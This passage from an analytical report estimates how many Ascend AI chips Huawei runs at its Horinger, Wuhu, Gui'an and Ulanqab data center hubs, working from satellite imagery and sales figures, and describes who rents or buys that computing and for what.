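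Satellite images also show signs of use, which matter because a finished building may still be empty. One image shows what appears to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have colored "ghosts" because a satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning blade appears in a different place in each. These signs show that cooling equipment is running but not how many chips it serves.

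For that step, Epoch AI used the reported rack occupancy for the whole Horinger district, about 76%, which reduces the 286 MW to about 216 MW. One of the four buildings had not yet opened in November 2026, which left 170 MW in operation.

Cottier and Bye then worked out which chips Huawei could have installed from estimates of its chip sales over time, assuming four months between sale and use. The first building would have received mostly 910C chips and some older 910Bs, and the later ones only 910Cs, giving a total of about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation. That is 1.5 kW per chip, close to the 1.46 kW implied by the outside estimate for a CloudMatrix 384.

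The last step converts the chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak arithmetic performance. Cottier and Bye count a 910C as 0.76 of an H100, based on Huawei's disclosures. The 105,000 910Cs provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the 910Bs bring the total to 81,000. The conversion does not account for software, and Epoch AI considers Huawei's much less mature than Nvidia's.

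Epoch's directory gives the growth of the site building by building:

| Date | Building | Total IT power | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1, west | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4, south | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5, south | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | Building 2, west | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | Building 6, south | 351 MW | 141,000 |

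The dates in the first three rows are when Epoch first judged from images that the buildings were operational, so the buildings may have opened earlier.

Cottier and Bye give a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for the chips now in operation. The upper limit is nearly four times the lower. Each step of the estimate multiplies the result of the previous one, so an error in any step carries through to the final figure.

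The estimate of 81,000 cards assumes 76% occupancy. That figure covers a district with several owners, and Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier. If Huawei had filled every rack, the estimate would rise to 107,000. At the 58% average that Guo Nan gave for Chinese data centers, it would fall to 62,000.

Power per card matters at least as much. The newsletter China Research Collective gives 350 kW as its lowest figure for a supernode, which would mean 0.91 kW per card. The same electricity would then run about 65% more cards, raising the estimate to roughly 134,000, near the top of the interval. But the newsletter has been unreliable on other points.

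The estimate could also be too high. Operators often install spare cooling units, which would make a building look more powerful than it is. Some racks may hold ordinary servers, since Cottier and Bye expect the campus to have a wide range of users. If half the computing power went to such servers, the estimate would fall to about 40,000 cards.

The mix of 910B and 910C chips matters less at the upper end. Filling the first building entirely with 910Cs would add only about 2,000 H100-equivalents.

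Even the upper limit is small beside the largest American site. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7% of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's list of the world's largest AI data centers now puts Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which would make Horinger's share 5.5%. Colossus 2 may have grown since their comparison, or Cottier and Bye may have included Horinger's fourth building, which would raise the share to 7%.

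Horinger has about 14% of Colossus 2's IT power but a smaller share of its peak computing, so it uses around 2.5 times as much power per unit of peak computing. Patel and colleagues calculated the same disadvantage for the CloudMatrix 384 against Nvidia's GB200 system.

Horinger is large by Chinese standards. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites two estimates of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for the whole country, of which Horinger would have about 3%. It describes the estimates as accurate only to within a factor of ten.

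### Wuhu, Gui'an and Ulanqab

Cottier and Bye reviewed AI data centers across China's main hubs and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They are Huawei's Wuhu site and a campus in Ulanqab that belongs to VNET, a Chinese data center operator.

If Wuhu only matches Horinger, it has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 107,000 cards if they are all 910Cs. "Slightly exceed" allows for more. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts the VNET campus at 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 50% more than Horinger. If Wuhu exceeded Horinger by the same proportion, it would have about 162,000 910C cards. That is close to Huawei's 160,000, but it is based on the size of VNET's campus, so it is not evidence of a 160,000-card cluster in Wuhu.

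The two Huawei campuses are about the same size, which supports the comparison, but only weakly, because much of the land at both may still be empty. Horinger covers 5,963 *mu* (398 hectares), according to China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023), and Wuhu covers about 6,000 *mu*.

Epoch also estimates that one building in Wuhu, similar to those at Horinger, took 550 days to become fully operational. Huawei began the 3D building in June 2025, so at that pace it would be fully operational in late December 2026, and it may not be full yet. Huawei designed it to go up faster than conventional buildings, but installing and testing thousands of cards also takes time.

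Horinger and Wuhu together probably contain more than 160,000 cards, but they are over 1,000 km apart, and Huawei's 2025 statement was about a cluster in one data center. A company can own that many cards without being able to use them all for a single training job.

For Gui'an there is at least a rough upper limit. The 90 exaflops reported for the whole district in the summer of 2025 equal the peak output of about 115,000 910C cards. Huawei's share must have been smaller, because other companies also have AI equipment there. Huawei could have more now, since construction has continued.

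Ulanqab's card count is the hardest to estimate. Huawei and the city agreed in 2013 to build the data center, according to Huanqiu's *打造“Token之都”,华为云助力乌兰察布成为绿色AI算力新高地*, so many of its servers may predate the AI service. Huawei has reported that CloudMatrix 384 systems are installed there, but not how many.

VNET's campus is also in Ulanqab and uses Ascend 910C chips, so it is easy to mistake for Huawei's hub. Epoch believes, with little certainty, that the chips belong to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Huawei Cloud probably doesn't rent out these cards, about 162,000 in all, so they should not be counted in its Ulanqab total.

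Horinger should also remain separate from Ulanqab. In August 2025, Gizmochina listed the hubs as Gui'an, Ulanqab, "Horqin" and Wuhu. "Horqin" is probably a mistranslation of Horinger, which is in a different part of Inner Mongolia. If so, Huawei was then treating Horinger as a fourth hub and not as another name for Ulanqab.

If Cottier and Bye's search missed nothing, Huawei's sites at Gui'an and Ulanqab are each smaller than Horinger, with the equivalent of fewer than 107,000 910C cards. Adding the estimate for Wuhu puts the total for the three hubs somewhere between 107,000 and 375,000. The lower end assumes almost no cards outside Wuhu, which contradicts Huawei's statements about the other two sites. All of these numbers share the wide error margin of the Horinger estimate. The number of physical cards could be higher for the same computing capacity, because the older hubs probably still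 have many 910Bs, which are much less powerful than 910Cs.

### Are there enough chips?

Sales provide a check on these estimates. Epoch estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910C and 600,000 910B chips by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have used about 11% of the 910Cs, which is plausible for one of Huawei's own flagship sites. The check is not fully independent, because Cottier and Bye used the same sales estimates to decide which chips were in the buildings.

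The three hubs probably have well under 375,000 cards, the top of the range. If they had that many, with 105,000 at Horinger and 162,000 at VNET's campus, these sites would have taken 71% of all the 910Cs sold. Only about 265,000 would remain for every other buyer, including the state telecoms carriers.

Huawei's count of supernodes leads to a similar conclusion. If Wuhu is as large as Horinger, filling those two sites and VNET's campus with 384-card supernodes would take about 970 of them. Huawei reported "more than 1,000" in total, which would leave very few for Gui'an, Ulanqab and everyone else. Most likely, many 910Cs are in ordinary eight-card servers, though the estimates for individual sites could also be too high.

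Export controls limit how many cards Huawei can add. American and allied restrictions on chipmaking equipment have kept SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 7-nanometer technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Huawei therefore relied heavily on foreign parts for the 910C. Patel and colleagues estimated that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had supplied 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Epoch's sales figures for each chip are below these numbers, so they are compatible with that estimate.

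Memory is now the tighter constraint. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, because ordinary memory cannot supply data fast enough for many AI tasks. A teardown of the 910C found HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese manufacturers are still increasing their own HBM production, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026.

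Forecasts of Huawei's output have tended to rise. The Council on Foreign Relations treated 800,000 chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch later settled on the same 800,000 as its own estimate. For 2026 its median forecast is 1.5 million:

| Chip | Forecast for 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that does not require HBM |
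| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Mostly Chinese HBM, some smuggled |

Together these chips would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to ship in the same year. The figures cover all the chips of this kind that Huawei makes, and the hubs compete for them with outside buyers such as ByteDance and the state carriers.

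The shift to the Ascend 950 also reduces the computing power per card. Epoch rates the 950DT at about half an H100, compared with 0.76 for the 910C. Building 6 at Horinger can reportedly hold 100,000 Ascend 950 cards, but Epoch expects it to add only 37,000 H100-equivalents at 76% occupancy. A hub that doubled its number of cards by adding 950DTs to its 910Cs would increase its peak 8-bit computing power by only about two-thirds.

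## Who uses the clusters, and for what

Companies can rent Ascend cards in Huawei's data centers, pay by the token for the output of a model that Huawei runs, or buy a CloudMatrix system and install it in their own building. A system in a customer's own building adds no computing capacity to the hubs, but news reports often don't distinguish between the three.

### Renting, paying per token and buying

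| Arrangement | What the customer controls | What the customer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Renting cards | The model, the software and how long the machines run | Time on the machines |
| Paying per token | Which model to use and how quickly it must answer | Text the model reads and writes |
| Buying a system | The whole machine, including who else may use it | The hardware, then the building, power and staff |

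Huawei Cloud's *GPU Accelerated Cloud Server (GACS)* lists Ascend servers for rent by use, by the month or year, or at a spot price that changes with demand. A customer on a yearly contract pays even when the cards are idle, so renting this way suits companies with steady work and engineers who can run their own models.

Huawei bears the cost of idle cards under its token service. It started the service in March 2025, moved it onto CloudMatrix 384 in August and formally launched that version in September. *华为云Tokens服务接入384超节点* (张, 2025) describes a premium version and three others, online, nearline and offline, which differ in how soon the work needs an answer. The service's models include DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and Huawei's Pangu, as well as image and video generators.

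The 2025 reports of about ten buyers concern the third arrangement. TweakTown's *Huawei begins deliveries of CloudMatrix 384 AI clusters in China* relays a Financial Times report that ten unnamed clients had added the system to their own data centers. World Energy reports a maximum price of $8.2 million, which would be about $21,000 for each of the 384 cards, including its share of the processors and network. If each client bought one system, they would have 3,840 cards in total.

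State carriers buy far more. China Mobile bought more than 72,000 Ascend cards in two rounds for 11.7 billion yuan, according to a November 2026 item on the financial site CFi.CN. That is about 160,000 yuan ($24,000) per card, close to the CloudMatrix figure. China Telecom has Ascend 950 supernodes in a pool of about 10,000 cards. The carriers also rent out computing, so a company can use Ascend chips in the cloud without being a Huawei Cloud customer.

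### What the customer totals count

All the published totals come from Huawei:

| Date | Total | What Huawei counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 321 | Customers of its AI computing service |
| 16 May 2025 | More than 600 | Enterprises served since the Ascend service began |
| 20 June 2025 | More than 1,300 | Customers of its AI cloud service |
| 19 September 2025 | 1,805 | Customers worldwide of its AI computing service |
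| September 2026 | More than 3,500 | Customers served by "Agentic Infra" |

Huawei did not define "customer" in any of these announcements, so the word could cover both a company that rents thousands of cards and one that sends a few requests to a model. The totals also leave out people who use the clusters indirectly, through a company that rents cards from Huawei and sells access to a model.

The customer total more than doubled in the five weeks between May and June 2025. The May figure comes from a speech by Huang Jin, reported in *华为云黄瑾:昇腾云CloudMatrix 384 超节点六大科技创新,定义下一代AI基础设施* (张, 2025). It covered everyone served since the start, so it should have been the more inclusive count. Huawei may have signed up hundreds of customers in those weeks, but it is at least as likely that it used an old figure in May or began to include token customers in June.

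The 2026 figure of 3,500 customers covers "Agentic Infra", so it doesn't continue the earlier series. *Huawei is building an open agentic cloud* (Gibson, 2026) describes Agentic Infra as Huawei's name for a group of products that includes the Ascend 950 cluster service, a storage system and access to ready-made models. Some of the 3,500 may never have rented a card. The increase from 321 to 1,805 customers is better evidence of growth because Huawei gave both numbers together and for the same service, but it doesn't measure how much computing they used.

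A claim that Gui'an and Ulanqab support more than 1,000 financial AI applications a day is even vaguer. It could mean 1,000 different programs or one program that ran 1,000 times, and an application could be a bank's main chatbot or a script that sorts invoices overnight. The figure is also separate from the "more than 1,000 deployed projects" that Huawei announced in September 2026, which cover finance, healthcare, manufacturing and other fields.

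### Named customers

In June 2025 Huawei Cloud named five customers of the service: the internet company Sina, the model host SiliconFlow, the AI developer ModelBest, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the security and search company 360. It did not say which hub each one uses. Huawei markets the three hubs as one network that reaches 19 groups of cities within 10 milliseconds, so some customers may not know or care which site runs their workloads.

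360's Nano Search used the token service to handle "tens of thousands" of content generation requests a day, Huawei Cloud said in September 2025. That is a small workload for such a large machine. If each request produced 1,000 tokens of text, 90,000 requests would take 90 million tokens. One card could generate 168 million a day at the 1,943 tokens per second that Huawei and SiliconFlow measured. The work would be spread over many cards shared with other customers, and images or video would need more computing.

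Two smaller companies have built products on the same model service. 今日人才 offers a "digital employee" that handles users' requests, and 方寸无忧, based in Beijing, helps government offices and companies with official documents.

Most other uses are known only by type. Huang said in May 2025 that hundreds of customers in government, retail, healthcare, insurance, mining and other fields were running DeepSeek models on the service for assistants, customer service, search and writing.

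### SiliconFlow and DeepSeek-R1

SiliconFlow, a Huawei customer founded in Beijing in August 2023, runs open models and sells other companies access to them. According to an AI-generated timeline in Caixin Global's *Boost Inference to Follow in DeepSeek's Footsteps, AI Veteran Tells Chinese Firms* (2025), SiliconFlow served DeepSeek's V2 model on Nvidia H100s in May 2024. When V3 came out that December, the timeline says, it used Ascend chips because of cost.

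The best-documented result is from the joint test with Huawei on the next model, DeepSeek-R1. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* presented it as a win over Nvidia's H100 and H800, but the comparison was of output relative to each chip's peak speed. In absolute terms, the card produced 1,943 tokens per second, about 11% fewer than the H100 result and 5% more than the H800's average in DeepSeek's own service.

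In September 2025 Huawei compared CloudMatrix 384 with a weaker chip, saying that the system delivered three to four times as much inference performance per card as Nvidia's H20. Nvidia made the H20 for China with much less computing power than the H100, to comply with American export rules.

SiliconFlow charged $0.58 per million input tokens and $2.29 per million output tokens for a May 2025 version of R1. At these prices and the measured speeds, a card running nonstop would bring in about $16 an hour writing answers or about $12 an hour reading prompts. It would take eight to eleven weeks to recover the card's $21,000 share of the cost of a CloudMatrix system, before paying for electricity, staff or the building.

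Real sales would be lower, because demand falls at night and the price may also apply to other chips. Generating each token faster would also reduce revenue, because the card's total throughput falls. At 15 milliseconds per token, its throughput in the joint test would bring in only about $4.40 an hour. This helps explain why Huawei offers slower versions of its token service for work that can wait.

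### Training, inference and Huawei's own models

The evidence from outside customers is mostly about inference. SiliconFlow, 360 and the hundreds of DeepSeek users all run already-trained models. Demand for inference has grown quickly, with China's daily token use rising from 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 30 trillion in June 2025, according to figures 张 reported from a Huawei event.

Huawei's main example of training is its own Pangu family of models. In June 2025 the company said it had trained these models, including a new one with 718 billion parameters, on the hardware and software of its AI cloud service. This is decent evidence that the service can train a large model, but weaker evidence that an outside company could use it to do so, since Huawei's researchers can design a model around the chip and ask the people who built it for help.

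One outside user, the Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences, made its own crop-breeding model by training Pangu further on scientific papers and biological data. Its researchers used the model to make a rice strain about 25% shorter and less likely to fall over, without reducing the yield.

Many companies that Huawei presents as Pangu users only apply the finished models. China Southern Airlines uses one to forecast passenger numbers and ticket prices, and Conch Cement uses another to predict the strength of its clinker, the material it grinds into cement. These companies might not use the hubs, because Huawei Cloud also installs equipment at smaller sites near its customers.

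The same cards can run both training and inference. Huang described a system that runs inference during the day, when people are using the models, and training at night. He said it could raise the cards' utilization by more than 30%. This suits short training jobs, but a job that stops every morning takes much longer to finish, so training large models probably requires dedicated cards.

### Software difficulties

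For DeepSeek-R1, Huawei and SiliconFlow had to convert the model to INT8 and write new versions of many basic operations. This work is consistent with Cottier and Bye's view that Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

Huawei's Zhang reported that throughput rose from 600 tokens per second per card on ordinary Ascend servers to 2,400 on CloudMatrix 384 after repeated tuning. The supernode's faster network accounts for part of the gain, but customers who rent cards and run untuned software shouldn't expect the advertised speed. Tuning can also reduce quality. Huawei said its image service was twice as fast as mainstream platforms, with a slight loss of image quality.

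Undetected hardware faults have been another difficulty. They can slow a training job or spoil its results, and the customer may blame the model. According to Huang, new monitoring tools could raise the share of faults the system detects from 40% to 90%.

Huawei has responded by adapting more models itself and bringing in outside programmers. By May 2025 it had adapted more than 160 models, so customers who want a popular open model can usually avoid the problem. Those with unusual models still need CANN, the software layer between a model and the Ascend chip. CFi.CN reports that outsiders now make up more than 61% of CANN's developers, which suggests growing interest but doesn't show how well the software works.

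### Customers abroad

Customers outside China have been able to rent Ascend 950 clusters since 30 November 2026. Huawei plans to add AgentArts, its platform for building AI agents, on 30 December. Demand is strong in Southeast Asia and the United Arab Emirates, according to IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026). Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's leaders, says customers are interested because they want more than one supplier. Russia, which cannot buy American AI chips because of sanctions, may also benefit.

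Huawei has not announced where these clusters are, but most of the computing is probably in China. In September, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had put off selling its AI chips worldwide. In June, Huawei was only considering Ascend chips for Latin America, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes Malaysia and Egypt as markets Huawei was exploring.

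The cluster that opened in November for foreign users is in Shantou, on the coast of Guangdong province, beside a station where China Telecom's undersea cables come ashore. Users' data travels to Shantou, a model processes it there, and only the results go back, which ServerNews calls "token export". From Dubai, some 6,200 km away, the round trip through fiber takes at least 60 milliseconds. For many customers, that delay will matter less than their data entering China, because some governments and banks have to keep their data in their own country.

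A separate company, Guangdong Tianyima Information Industry, operates the Shantou cluster, which is outside Huawei's three hubs. In September, Huawei also opened a cluster for up to 1,024 Ascend 950 cards with China Telecom's Shanghai branch. The cluster Huawei Cloud rents out is the same size, so some of its Ascend 950 customers, Chinese or foreign, may be using machines outside the hubs.

Renting chips in China to foreign customers avoids exporting the chips but does not ease the shortage, because those chips are then unavailable to Chinese customers. A new ban on Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips may further increase Chinese demand. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, expects the ban to hurt China's AI industry in the short term and speed up the development of domestic alternatives.
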